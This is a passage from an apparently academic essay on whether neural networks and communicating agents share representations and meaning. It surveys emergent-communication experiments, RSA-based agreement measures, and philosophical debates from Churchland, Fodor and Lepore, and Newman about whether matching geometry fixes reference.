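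Several experiments support parts of the model. Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a representation as a few active features from a large set. The resulting features often agreed more across images and text than the original representations did. Subtracting each model's average representation, a simple way to reduce bias, also raised agreement. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than rare ones, as expected if more data reduces noise. But common words may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how models split them into tokens, so this evidence is only suggestive.

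### Why the theorems are compatible

The KL counterexample and the JEPA theorem concern different objectives. Whitened training measures distances between representations directly, while the KL divergence compares only output probabilities, which can be almost equal even when the representations are not.

The difference matters most when training is good but not perfect. Suppose a whitened encoder's loss exceeds the minimum by e, and the spectral gap is $\delta=\mu_k-\mu_{k+1}$. Each unit of overlap that the encoder loses with the best k patterns costs at least 2δ, so

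$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sin^2\theta_i \le \frac{e}{2\delta}$$

where the angles $\theta_i$ measure how far the encoder's k-dimensional space is tilted away from the optimal one. As the loss approaches its minimum, the encoder must approach the optimal representation, up to rotation. In the four-word example, δ is 0.4, so an excess loss of 0.08 limits the sum to 0.1. Without a gap, the bound disappears, which is Li's objection. Softmax training has no comparable bound, because the pentagon models can come as close as we like to the minimum loss without their embeddings moving at all.

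Current language models use the softmax objective, so the JEPA theorem doesn't explain why they agree with one another or with vision models. They may agree because training tends to find similar solutions among the many good ones. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) shows this for deep networks with only linear layers. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, leads such networks to the same representation up to a rotation, even when their widths and depths differ and even though most of the equally good solutions do not agree. Nobody has proved a similar result for the nonlinear networks used in practice.

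## Can communicating agents settle on a shared code that carries little meaning?

The models compared so far mostly learned without contact with each other. Research on emergent communication instead studies agents that learn together and invent a code as they exchange messages. Training pushes these agents to adapt to each other, so high agreement between them is expected. The question is whether the code also refers to anything in the world, for example whether one of its symbols stands for dogs.

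Most experiments use a referential game, a descendant of the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969.

1. A speaker receives a target image. In some versions it also sees a second image, the distractor.
2. It sends one or more symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The symbols mean nothing at the start.
3. A listener receives the symbols and both images in random order, and picks one image.
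4. If it picks the target, both agents get a reward, and training makes the choices that led to it more likely.

After thousands of rounds the listener is often right nearly every time.

### Agents that match each other but not the images

The worry that agents might succeed with a code that carries little meaning goes back to *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018). The agents in that study played a communication game with photographs of 463 kinds of object and a vocabulary of 100 symbols. Each agent received the output of a late layer in a trained image classifier, which groups objects by kind fairly well, and turned it into its own representation. The agents learned the game in 96 of 100 runs. In those runs, RSA between the speaker's and the listener's representations averaged 0.98, but RSA between either agent's representations and the input was only 0.33. In the four failed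 runs, the agents agreed less with each other (0.39) and more with the input (0.58 for the speaker and 0.42 for the listener).

Photographs of the same kind of object moved apart in the speaker. Their average similarity was 1.94 standard deviations above the average for all pairs in the input, but 0.57 above it in the speaker. A harmless kind of collapse would have moved them closer together, for example by merging all dogs, which the agents never had to tell apart because the two images always showed different kinds of object. Among the pairs that shifted most, two photographs of avocados went from a cosine similarity of 0.82 to −0.27, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94. Such values would be unusual for vectors spread evenly over many directions, so dimensional collapse may have played a part, but Bouchacourt and Baroni did not measure effective rank.

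They then gave the trained agents pairs of random vectors instead of photographs. The listener still picked the target 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they swapped target and distractor, the speaker's most probable symbol changed for more than 99% of these pairs. The symbols therefore seem to describe how the target differs from the distractor, which is possible because this speaker sees both.

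The noise test is weaker evidence that the agents had lost the concepts, because a rule that involves a concept can also work on noise. For example, if a symbol meant "the target scores higher on the classifier's dog feature", it would still distinguish two random vectors, since one always scores higher. The way the avocados drifted apart is better evidence. A harder version of the game, in which the listener gets different photographs of the same two kinds of object, reduced the drift but did not remove it. Only 19 of 100 runs of this version succeeded, with an RSA of 0.90 between the agents and about 0.4 between the agents and the input.

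Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, found the same drift with everyday photographs and DINOv2 as the vision model. They point out that two agents can have a high RSA either because both stay close to the images or because both have left them. Their remedy was to add a penalty to the training loss:

$$(1-\mathrm{RSA}_{SL}) + (1-\mathrm{RSA}_{SI}) + (1-\mathrm{RSA}_{LI})$$

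where S is the speaker, L the listener and I the input. The first term alone would not help, since drifting together satisfies it. With all three terms the agents stayed close to the input and played just as well, so the drift is not something the game requires. They did no better, however, on image pairs that differ in how the same things relate, such as a tree that has fallen on a car and a car that has hit a tree.

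### What the game rewards

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, explain mathematically why the game permits such codes. They call a code semantically consistent if two inputs that share a message are, on average, more alike than two inputs chosen at random. If X is a random input and S(X) the message for it, the condition is

$$\text{average over messages } m \text{ of } \mathrm{Var}[X \mid S(X)=m] \;<\; \mathrm{Var}[X]$$

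where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. They compare the referential game, which they call discrimination, with a reconstruction game, in which the listener has to produce the input itself and the loss is the squared distance from the original.

If the listener can learn any rule, its best answer to a message in the reconstruction game is the average of all inputs that share that message. The remaining loss then equals the left side of the condition above, so minimising the loss makes the code as consistent as possible. Therefore, if the speaker can learn at least one consistent code, every optimal code is consistent.

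In the discrimination game, the best listener rules out every candidate for which the speaker would have sent a different message, and guesses among the rest. With one distractor drawn at random, the speaker's loss is proportional to

$$\sum_m P(m)^2$$

where P(m) is how often the speaker sends message m. The inputs themselves do not appear in this expression. Any code that uses all its messages equally often is optimal, even one that assigns them at random.

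The four words from the first section show the difference. Suppose the speaker has two messages, and the inputs are the words' positions in model A, whose total variance is 5. (The distractor can be the same word as the target, in which case the listener has to guess.)

| Words that share a message | Sum of P(m)² | Listener picks correctly | Variance within messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat and dog; car and lorry | 0.5 | 75% | 0.5 |
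| cat and lorry; dog and car | 0.5 | 75% | 4.5 |
| cat and car; dog and lorry | 0.5 | 75% | 5 |
| all four | 1 | 50% | 5 |

The discrimination game cannot distinguish the first three codes, since a speaker and listener could agree perfectly on any of them. The reconstruction game favours the first. The second code groups cats with lorries but still counts as semantically consistent, so the definition is a weak one. The discrimination game does penalise the collapsed code in the last row. Code collapse is therefore a separate fault from lack of meaning, because a code can make full use of its messages and still group inputs arbitrarily.

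The theorem shows that meaningless codes can be optimal, but not that training will find them. Ben Zion and colleagues trained agents on two sets of images with 40 distractors and compared each code with a version that shuffled which images got which message. On handwritten digits, the variance within messages was 64% lower than in the shuffled version after reconstruction training and 31% lower after discrimination training. On pictures of coloured shapes, the reductions were 48% and 18%. The discrimination codes were less consistent than the reconstruction codes, but not arbitrary. They also used fewer messages, 402 against 2,524 on the digits, although in theory agents trained to discriminate should do best by using as many as possible. Ben Zion and colleagues do not explain this gap. Their definition uses distance between inputs as a proxy for difference in meaning, which they acknowledge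 is doubtful for raw pixels.

### When agents do learn categories

The choice of distractors strongly affects how well a code works. If the distractor in the four-word game always comes from the other class, so that cats and dogs appear only against cars and lorries, the listener succeeds every time with the first code and still 75% of the time with the second and third. Ben Zion and colleagues prove more generally that distractors from other classes favour messages that each cover a single class.

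Bernard, Mickus and Takamura (2024), in *The Emergence of High-Level Semantics in a Signaling Game*, provide experimental evidence consistent with this. Each of their computer-generated images shows one object with five two-valued features: shape, size, colour, vertical position and horizontal position. Images that match on all five belong to the same category. The speaker sees one image but not the distractor.

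They measured the probability the listener assigns to the right category when another image from that category replaces the speaker's own. They also measured abstractness, which is twice the probability that the listener chooses such a substitute over the speaker's own image. Abstractness is 1 if the message contains nothing specific to the speaker's image and 0 if the listener can always tell which image the speaker saw.

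| Images given to the listener in training | Right category | Abstractness |
|---|---|---|
| Another image of the category, and a distractor from a different one | 0.986 | 0.992 |
| The speaker's own image, and a distractor from a different category | 0.992 | 0.853 |
| The speaker's own image, and a random distractor | 0.771 | 0.511 |

These are medians over 40 runs. Bernard and colleagues had expected the agents in the second row to rely on simple cues such as the shade of the background, which would have been enough to win. The agents began with details of particular images but gradually moved to categories over 1,000 epochs of training. Simple classifiers could read size, colour and position from their messages with about 99% accuracy, and shape with 82%.

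When the distractors were random, as in Ben Zion and colleagues' main theorem, the messages conveyed category information only partly. Bernard and colleagues added a third agent that generated fake images from the speaker's messages to fool the listener. This raised abstractness from 0.511 to 0.594 but left the category score unchanged.

Bouchacourt and Baroni also drew their distractors from other kinds of object, and their agents did not learn the concepts. One likely reason is that their speaker saw both images and could send a comparison, whereas a speaker that can't see the distractor has to describe the target. The later study also used much simpler images, in which five features account for most of the variation. Nobody has yet varied these two factors separately.

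### A listener that can refuse

In a referential game both agents learn from the same reward. Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, removed it. Each of their two agents has a pretrained vision model, which stays fixed, and a language module that starts from random weights. Messages are captions of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100. In the main experiment the vision models are a larger and a smaller version of DINOv2, and RSA between their representations of the same photographs is 0.417. Training covers about 118,000 photographs, and for each one:

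1. The agents receive differently cropped and flipped copies of the photograph.
2. The speaker proposes a caption c\*, and the listener generates its own caption c.
3. The listener works out how probable its own visual representation h would be given each caption. It accepts the speaker's caption with probability

$$r=\min\left(1,\;\frac{p(h\mid c^*)}{p(h\mid c)}\right)$$

4. The listener then trains on whichever caption won.

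The agents swap roles after each pass through the photographs. The listener always accepts a proposed caption that fits its evidence better than its own does, and it accepts one that fits half as well with probability one half. This is an approximate form of the Metropolis–Hastings rule from statistics, meant to find captions that both agents' evidence supports. Neither agent has access to the other's representations.

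Ochiai and colleagues replaced the third step with four other rules to find out whether it matters. After 40 rounds, they tested the agents on 5,000 new photographs. Message agreement is RSA between the two agents' captions, where the distance between two captions is the share of their five positions that differ. Visual information is the share of variation in the other agent's visual representations that a linear predictor can recover from the captions, minus the share it recovers after shuffling. In text-to-image retrieval, one agent sees ten photographs and has to pick the one that matches the other's caption, so guessing gives 10%.

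| Listener's rule | Message agreement | Visual information | Text-to-image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.872 | 0.286 | 62.0% |
| Use a separate image–caption matching score | 0.718 | 0.099 | 38.3% |
| Accept everything | 0.774 | 0.037 | 15.8% |
| Accept at random, as often as the full method | 0.011 | 0.009 | 10.0% |
| Accept nothing | 0.042 | 0.039 | 9.8% |

Agents that accepted everything ended up with an average of 3.5 different captions for all 5,000 photographs, compared with 90.8 for agents using the full method. A likely reason is that the accept-everything rule does not remove captions that fit the photograph badly. Each agent trains to reproduce the other's captions, so captions that are already common become more common.

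Message agreement alone doesn't reveal this collapse. Accepting everything ranks second on message agreement, ahead of the matching rule, which gave more than twice the retrieval. RSA tests whether the agents' captions differ on the same pairs of photographs. It doesn't measure how many distinct captions they use, so agents with only two captions could score 1, even after calibration, like the two cat-and-dog models. RSA between captions and images also barely reflected the collapse, at 0.094 when agents accepted everything and 0.127 with the full method. That difference is no larger than the variation between runs.

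The number of captions limits how accurate retrieval can be. With 3.5 equally common captions, several of the ten candidates would usually share the right one, so even a perfect listener would succeed only about 34% of the time. With 90.8, the limit would be about 95%. The actual accuracy of 15.8% is less than half the 34% limit, so the few surviving captions were probably very unequal in frequency or only loosely related to what the photographs showed.

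Results for retrieval in the other direction, from a photograph to one of ten captions, need more caution. Agents that accepted everything scored 52.8%, which is higher than is possible with 3.5 captions if the software breaks ties at random. The scoring probably gave credit when several candidates had the same caption. Agents that accepted at random also scored 47.8% in this direction, although they were at chance in the first.

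All these figures are averages over only three random seeds. Message agreement under the accept-everything rule had a standard deviation of 0.236, so the gap between 0.774 and 0.872 is weak evidence of a difference. The gap in retrieval is several times larger than the variation between seeds. Ochiai and colleagues left another seed out of all their results because the accept-everything agents had collapsed to one caption, a single token repeated five times, which makes RSA undefined. Leaving out the worst failure makes the rule look better than it was.

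They also tested the full method with different vision models. In the table below, a shared caption is one that both agents gave to at least ten of the same photographs.

| Vision models | RSA between them | Message agreement | Shared captions | Text-to-image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 0.937 | 77.7 | 75.5% |
| Larger and smaller DINOv2 | 0.417 | 0.872 | 47.3 | 62.0% |
| DINOv2 and MAE, a model trained to fill in missing parts of images | 0.074 | 0.673 | 11.0 | 35.5% |

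As the private representations became less alike, the agents shared fewer captions. The last pair's shared captions also covered a broader mixture of objects. For that pair, message agreement was lower than under the accept-everything rule, but retrieval was more than twice as high.

### Shared signs for emotions

*Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (Zhang, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same acceptance rule. Its two agents received recordings of actors speaking with eight emotions. One agent's recordings were of men and the other's were of women. The input combined facial movements, the sound of the voice and a simulated bodily signal for how pleasant and how arousing the experience was. For each recording, the speaker could send one of nine signs, or at most 3.2 bits. The table gives averages over ten runs. Agreement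 on signs is measured by Cohen's kappa. The last row shows how well each agent's signs matched the acted emotions, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

| | No communication | Selective acceptance | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on signs | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Similarity of private representations | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Match with the acted emotions | 0.28 and 0.21 | 0.41 and 0.35 | 0.12 and 0.12 |

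Agreement on signs rose a great deal, while the similarity of the agents' private representations, measured by a form of RSA, did not change significantly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the narrow channel, since a single sign can change how an agent divides up its experiences but not how it represents them in detail. Agreement on signs also persisted despite large differences between the agents' simulated bodies. Kappa was still 0.49 when one agent was built to respond to happy recordings as if they were unpleasant. Two agents can therefore agree fairly well on signs while their representations have little in common, so a score for one is a poor guide to the other.

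Accepting everything again produced the worst categories, but this time agreement on signs was also low, so the rule doesn't always produce the misleadingly high agreement seen with captions.

The match with emotions is less impressive than it appears because information about the emotion labels reached both agents indirectly. Zhang and colleagues stress that they gave the agents no labels, but they generated the simulated bodily signal from each recording's emotion label. When the agents had only faces and voices, kappa was 0.38 with selective acceptance and 0.34 when they accepted everything, a difference well within the variation between runs. In that condition, the match with the acted emotions was about 0.2 with selective acceptance and only slightly lower without it.

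### Successful misunderstandings

Communication can also succeed when the code has not collapsed but the agents use it in opposite ways. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, put a speaker and a listener in separate rooms. The speaker sees a red or green light and sends a signal, and the listener then opens or closes a switch. One action is right for each colour, but neither agent knows which. Both learn whether they succeeded, but the speaker never sees the action and the listener never sees the light. The agents take turns as speaker and listener.

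In 1,000 repetitions with two agents, coordination became perfect. Yet in only about half of the final rounds did the listener do what the speaker would have done on hearing the same signal. Suppose that red requires opening the switch and green requires closing it, and that the agents have come to use a signal "ba" as follows:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Sends "ba" when the light is | red | green |
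| On hearing "ba" | closes the switch | opens the switch |

Two agents can succeed in every round while using the same signal for different colours. When A sees red and sends "ba", B correctly opens the switch. When B sees green and sends "ba", A correctly closes it. Each agent sends the other signal for the other colour, and its partner again responds correctly. This can happen because an agent learns to send signals and to interpret them separately.

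Success rates can't reveal the mismatch, and only some agreement scores can. RSA between the signals that A and B send for a series of lights would be 1, as when cat and car traded places in the first section, because the two agents distinguish the same lights. Kappa would be −1 because they never choose the same signal.

The misunderstanding begins to reduce reward when a third agent joins. The newcomer should open the switch when it hears "ba" from A but close it when it hears "ba" from B. Pairs whose agents had learned to use the signals the same way adapted to the newcomer, while pairs whose agents used them in opposite ways mostly did not. Average reward recovered to only 0.80 of the maximum after another 10,000 rounds.

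Three agents that all interact from the start avoid the problem, and the reason takes two lines. For a given signal, let $s_A$ be the light for which A sends it, and $r_A$ the light for which A's response to it would be right. Perfect coordination between every pair requires

$$s_A = r_B = r_C, \qquad s_B = r_A = r_C$$

so $s_A = s_B$, and the same argument covers C. With only two agents, the requirements are $s_A = r_B$ and $s_B = r_A$, which leave A and B free to differ.

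In Kondylidis and colleagues' experiments, the listener's action matched the speaker's intention in 98% of rounds when all three agents interacted. When two of the three never met during training, the figure fell to 50%, even though coordination was just as good. Adding a fourth agent did not help when the agents were split into two groups and talked only to members of the other group. They therefore suggest training two agents with a third to get them to share an interpretation. The third agent can be removed afterwards.

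## Does matching geometry amount to matching meaning?

Two agents can have an RSA of 1 while using "ba" for opposite lights, which suggests that matching geometry is not enough for matching meaning. But philosophers have defended a theory on which it is nearly enough. Paul Churchland proposed that a state of a brain or neural network gets its meaning from its place in a space of possible states, where nearby points have similar meanings. Critics named the view state-space semantics.

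In the space for perceiving faces, for example, each face is a point, and each axis measures a property that affects how similar faces look, such as the width of the nose. Churchland thought the human version has at least twenty axes. Some evidence supports the theory. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, point out that it would explain why people largely agree about which things are similar, and why they recognise a word faster just after a related one.

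If Churchland's theory is right, an agreement score measures shared meaning. The debate about the theory is therefore partly about scores like RSA, although it began before most of them existed.

### No common axes

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked the theory in a 1992 book. They argued that my concept and yours can have similar positions only if they are in the same space, and two spaces are the same only if their axes are. So we need to know when an axis in my head means the same as an axis in yours, but sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain.

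Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, illustrate this with the concept of Nebraska. Suppose you believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your space has an axis for closeness to Guadalajara and mine doesn't. The theory provides no way to measure how similar our two concepts of Nebraska are, because it defines similarity only within one space.

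They also ask what gives the axes their own meanings. If an axis gets its meaning from its place in a further space, the same question arises about that space. If an axis means redness because red things cause activity along it, then a representation of dogs could presumably get its meaning from dogs in the same way, and its position in the space would no longer be needed to explain what it means.

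### Comparing distances instead

Laakso and Cottrell addressed the first problem by ignoring the axes. They measured the distances between points within each network's hidden layer, then correlated the two sets of distances, which doesn't require knowing what any unit means. This is essentially representational similarity analysis (RSA), ten years before the paper that introduced the term.

They tried it on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the samples in one of four encodings, meant to resemble the sense organs of different species. Three encodings came from measurements of the light each sample reflected. The fourth, called "sequential", was the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627, with one unit for each digit. The number still carried information about colour because the list was ordered by colour.

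| Networks compared | Correlation between distances |
|---|---|
| Same encoding, different random starts, 3 hidden units | above 0.87 |
| Different light-based encodings, 3 hidden units | above 0.8 |
| Same encoding, from 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.93 on average |
| Light-based and sequential encodings, second experiment | about 0.3 |

Laakso and Cottrell concluded that individuals with different sense organs and different numbers of neurons can represent the world similarly. Their evidence is good for numbers of neurons but weaker for sense organs, because the three light-based encodings were already alike before training, with correlations from about 0.6 to nearly 1. The sequential encoding was the real test because it was almost uncorrelated with the others. It gave somewhat lower agreement in the first experiment and only about 0.3 in the second, which they attribute to shorter training.

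The networks did not simply copy their inputs, though. In the second experiment, distances in the hidden layer correlated with distances between the inputs at only 0.23 for the light-based encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one. What the networks shared was probably, in large part, the five categories they had learned. We can estimate how high this alone would push the score. About a fifth of all pairs of samples have the same colour. Suppose these pairs have a distance of 0 in both networks, while pairs of different colours have an average distance of 1 and a standard deviation of s. Suppose also that the networks disagree completely about which colours are closer to which. The expected correlation is then about

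$$\frac{0.16}{0.16+0.8\,s^2}$$

If each network put its five colours at random corners of a cube, s would be about 0.2 and the correlation about 0.83. Networks can therefore score just above 0.8 even if they agree only on which samples belong together. The scores of 0.93 probably also reflect some agreement about which colours are more alike.

In a longer paper in 2000, Laakso and Cottrell compared the order of the distances instead of their sizes. Shea (2003) reports in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* that all the trained networks with at least three hidden units again agreed closely.

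### What the reply answers

Churchland welcomed Laakso and Cottrell's method as a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore, who replied that it answers a different question, namely how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states. The axes in Laakso and Cottrell's networks are units, while those in the original theory are properties such as hardness or weight. Matching patterns of neural activity therefore don't establish matching meanings without a further argument.

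Suppose my concept of a rock has a position on three axes: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. Yours has the same position on these, but you also have an axis for how alive things are, and you think rocks are more alive than turtles. My space fits inside yours, yet it would be odd to say we have the same concept of a rock.

Shea argues that the objection assumes that each unit has its own meaning. On Shea's account, clusters of points carry the meaning, and each cluster represents the task-relevant property that its samples share. Networks with 3 and 10 hidden units can form the same clusters, so they can have the same contents without the same axes.

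This seems to me the best reply to the problem of common axes, but it gives up much of the original theory. On this view, meaning comes from the samples and the task, and geometry only shows which states belong together. If two networks had clusters for the same five colours but arranged them differently, Shea would assign them the same contents despite their low agreement score. A high score is good evidence of shared content only for networks that learned to give the same outputs for the same samples. Churchland's own later version also makes content depend on a point's causal relations to stable features of the environment, as well as on its position among other meaningful points.

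Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity of meaning could replace sameness of meaning in explaining what people do. Someone who wants a diamond and believes that a shop sells diamonds has a reason to go there. Believing that it sells zircons wouldn't give them that reason, however similar zircons are to diamonds. Whether a similarity matters depends on how the two things are alike, which a correlation of 0.93 doesn't measure. Shea replies that the method allows for sameness as the limiting case, a score of 1. But two models can score 1 and still use their representations differently, as the four-word example showed.

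Laakso and Cottrell's method, like RSA in general, also requires each point to be labeled with the input that produced it. The correlation tests whether the two arrangements match when points from the same input are paired, but it doesn't establish what the points stand for.

### Newman's objection

An argument from the 1920s suggests that the arrangement of the points, without labels, reveals very little about what they stand for. In 1927 Bertrand Russell held that we can learn only the structure of the world from physics, as Landini describes in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). *Is Structure Not Enough* quotes the theorem behind his reply: for any collection of things, one can find relations among them with any structure that their number allows. Learning that some relation with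 a given structure exists among the things therefore tells us little more than how many there are.

The theorem is easy to prove with distances. Take a model's representations $r_1,\dots,r_n$ and any n things in the world, $w_1,\dots,w_n$. Now define a relation between the things by

$$d_W(w_i,w_j)=d(r_i,r_j)$$

We could pair cat, dog, car and lorry in model A with a spoon, a cloud, a bank loan and the river Danube, and define the "distance" between any two of these things as the distance between their counterparts in the model. The spoon would then be close to the cloud and far from the loan, and the model's geometry would match these distances perfectly. If a model represented whatever has the same structure as its geometry, it would therefore represent every collection with the same number of items.

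The usual answer is that not every relation counts. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* proposes taking relations "in intension", so that a relation is more than a list of the pairs it holds between. *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* recounts that Newman anticipated this kind of retreat and thought it would force Russell to distinguish important relations from trivial ones, which most commentators have taken to be fatal. Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, notes a common complaint that replies to Newman give up the spirit of the original view. The complaint is understandable, since anyone who specifies a relation says more than that a structure exists.

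For neural networks, the answer is to count only relations the system learned or uses. This works well when we compare two models. Training fixes both sets of distances before we compare them, so they might not have matched, and shuffling the data shows how rarely a match arises by chance. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, makes a similar distinction. Knowing that some relations have a given structure is almost trivial, but knowing the structure of particular relations isn't, even if we don't know which objects they relate.

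Claims that a model mirrors the world need more care, because someone has to say which relation in the world it mirrors. For the Platonic hypothesis, Huh and colleagues specify how often events occur together. Without a specified relation, the claim that models converge on the structure of reality would be open to Newman's objection.

It is also unclear whether a network uses the distances that researchers measure. If a later layer only separates animals from vehicles, the distance between cat and dog makes no difference to it. Shea suggests weighting distances by how much each difference between points changes the next layer's response. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues raise a related concern about RSA by showing how mistaken inferences about the mechanism behind a score could produce contradictory findings about brains and vision networks.

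### Equal spacing hides the labels

Even if we accept a model's distances as the right relations, they may not determine which point is which. A relabelling π of the points goes undetected if it preserves every distance:

$$d(i,j)=d(\pi(i),\pi(j)) \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

Full neural collapse spaces the K classes equally, so all the distances between them are the same and all K! relabellings preserve them. With ten classes, there are 3,628,800 relabellings, and someone who lost the labels could only guess, getting one of the ten right on average. Two such classifiers can have a CKA of 1, but you still can't tell from their geometry which point stands for dogs.

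The four words in model A are less symmetrical. They form a rectangle, so 4 of their 24 relabellings preserve all the distances, including the one that leaves every word in place. Moving lorry from (−1, −2) to (−1, −3) makes all six distances different from one another. The table shows the largest change that each relabelling makes to any distance.

| Words that trade labels | Model A | Model A with lorry moved |
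|---|---|---|
| cat and dog; car and lorry | 0 | 0.91 |
| cat and car; dog and lorry | 0 | 0.82 |
| cat and lorry; dog and car | 0 | 0.91 |
| cat and dog only | 0.23 | 0.39 |

After the move, only the correct labelling preserves every distance. Uneven spacing therefore removes the ambiguity, but only if the spacing is uneven in nearly the same way in both models. If the second model's distances differ from these by about 0.4, swapping the cat and dog labels might fit as well as the correct labelling does.

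In the original model A, outside information about which point is cat is enough to identify the other three. But with K equally spaced points, one needs outside information about K−1 of them.

In *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) tested how well distances alone can identify matching concepts. They placed points at random on a plane, made a copy with each point slightly displaced, and gave their algorithm only the distances within each set. When the displacement had a standard deviation of 0.3% of the plane's width, the algorithm matched every point correctly in fewer than half of the trials with 3 points, 74% of those with 5 and 92% of those with 15. Larger sets were easier to match because each point had more distances to identify it by.

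These displacements are tiny compared with the differences between real models. Some failures also came from the algorithm, which often failed by proposing no matches at all. Goldstone and Rogosky regard the result as an answer to Fodor, because people can have corresponding concepts without having identical ones. They state explicitly that the result doesn't connect the concepts to anything in the world.

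### Matching images to words without pairs

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried the same thing with real vision and language models. They averaged a vision model's representations of each class of photographs, and a language model's representations of several phrases for each class. They then hid the pairing and looked for the assignment π of words to image classes that made the distances match best:

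$$\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\big(d_{\text{image}}(i,j)-d_{\text{text}}(\pi(i),\pi(j))\big)^2$$

For ten classes, a computer can try every assignment. Most of the more than thirty vision models did better than the 10% expected by chance. DINOv2, which learned without text or labels, did best, reaching 80% on CIFAR-10 with one language model and 100% on CINIC-10 with another. The two datasets contain the same ten classes, so these results are less varied evidence than they may appear.

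Finding the best assignment was essential. In one combination of models on CIFAR-10, the assignment with the lowest mismatch (0.32) was completely correct. A faster method that stopped at an average mismatch of 0.55 got only 38% of the classes right. The correct assignment stood out, but many wrong ones also fitted fairly well.

Larger sets were harder to match. The researchers selected subsets of different sizes from the 100 classes in each of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, and could match some of them accurately, mainly those with fewer than 40 classes. But they used the true pairing to pick classes whose distances agreed best, so the result shows that such classes exist, not that anyone could find them without already knowing the pairing. The decline with size also fits the earlier evidence that vision and language models agree mainly on coarse distinctions.

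Averaging the photographs in each class also requires labels to group them. In another test, Schnaus and colleagues had an algorithm sort the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten clusters and then matched the clusters to the ten words, both without using labels. Across six combinations of models, between 27% and 51% of photographs got the right label, which is well below ordinary classifiers but well above the 10% expected by chance. Two of the three vision models had been trained on labelled or captioned photographs. The third, DINOv2, had not, and it gave the best result.

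Some of the structure that makes this possible may not be learned. As the researchers shuffled captions among photographs, the match between distances declined steadily, even for untrained vision networks and raw pixels, though both started much lower. They suggest this happens because related things often appear against similar backgrounds, such as animals in green landscapes.

These results show that geometry can contain enough information to pair images with words, but not that it determines what a representation refers to. The researchers supplied ten words they knew described the ten classes. If the list had contained "wolf" instead of "dog", the best assignment would probably have matched the dogs to "wolf".

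The mistakes also count against a purely geometric theory of reference. When 8 of 10 classes are matched correctly, the other two must have swapped labels. If geometry fixed reference, the vision model's representation of one of those classes would refer to the other, even though photographs of the first class produce it. It is more natural to say that the matching procedure made a mistake, which means we rely on something other than geometry to decide what the representation is about.

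Even if the geometry of two models matched perfectly, their representations could refer to different things. Goldstone and Rogosky recall a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam about a planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition from water. A person on Earth and an identical person there could have the same internal states when thinking about "water", but Putnam argued that they would be thinking about different substances. Models trained on the two planets could likewise have identical geometry.

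Churchland's later theory makes the obvious addition to geometry, which is the causal history that links a representation to dogs or to water. This may not fully resolve the difficulty. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that Newman's objection extends to every causal theory of perception, and that anyone who holds such a theory must give up at least one ordinary belief about our judgements, such as the belief that the concepts in them refer to properties objects have independently of our minds.

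## Does emergent meaning require codes that have not collapsed?

A representation of dogs has to differ in some way when a dog is present, whether geometry, causal history or use links it to dogs. A completely collapsed model fails this test because it responds to every input in the same way. Milder collapse is harder to judge. A classifier that gives all dogs the same representation no longer distinguishes terriers from spaniels, and one could say either that it has lost some meaning or that it has acquired the concept of a dog.

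### A lost distinction cannot be recovered

The case against collapsed codes rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. The argument here is a reconstruction rather than anyone's stated position. Let M be a distinction among inputs, such as cat or dog, and let Z be the representation. If a later stage computes W from Z alone, then

$$I(M;W)\le I(M;Z)$$

where I(M;Z) is the number of bits that Z gives about M. Later layers, listeners and probes can lose information about M but can't add any. If Z gives none, nothing computed from Z can respond to the difference between a cat and a dog, so nothing computed from Z can mean one rather than the other.

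Model D from the first section, which merges cat with dog and car with lorry, shows how the loss depends on M. If the four words are equally common, D keeps the full bit that separates animals from vehicles. The answer to "is it a cat?" contains 0.81 bits, and D provides 0.31 of them, because knowing that something is an animal makes a cat more likely. D gives no information about whether the word belongs to the pair cat and car or the pair dog and lorry.

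The argument applies only if the distinction is completely gone, since even a tiny difference between two representations carries information. W must also depend only on Z, because another source could supply the missing distinction. For example, someone who hears the word "pet" while looking at a cat knows that it is a cat.

### Forgetting differences

On another view, to form a concept is to collapse some differences. Harnad (2005), in *To Cognize is to Categorize*, holds that a system categorises when it gives the same output for the same kind of input, rather than only for the exact same input. The paper's epigraph comes from Jorge Luis Borges's story about Funes, a man whose world contains only details. Borges writes there that to think is to forget differences, to generalise, to abstract. Lupyan (2026), in *Categorization*, likewise describes categorising as treating different things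 as the same. Categorising comes in degrees, since calling something an animal ignores more differences than calling it a dog or a Schnauzer.

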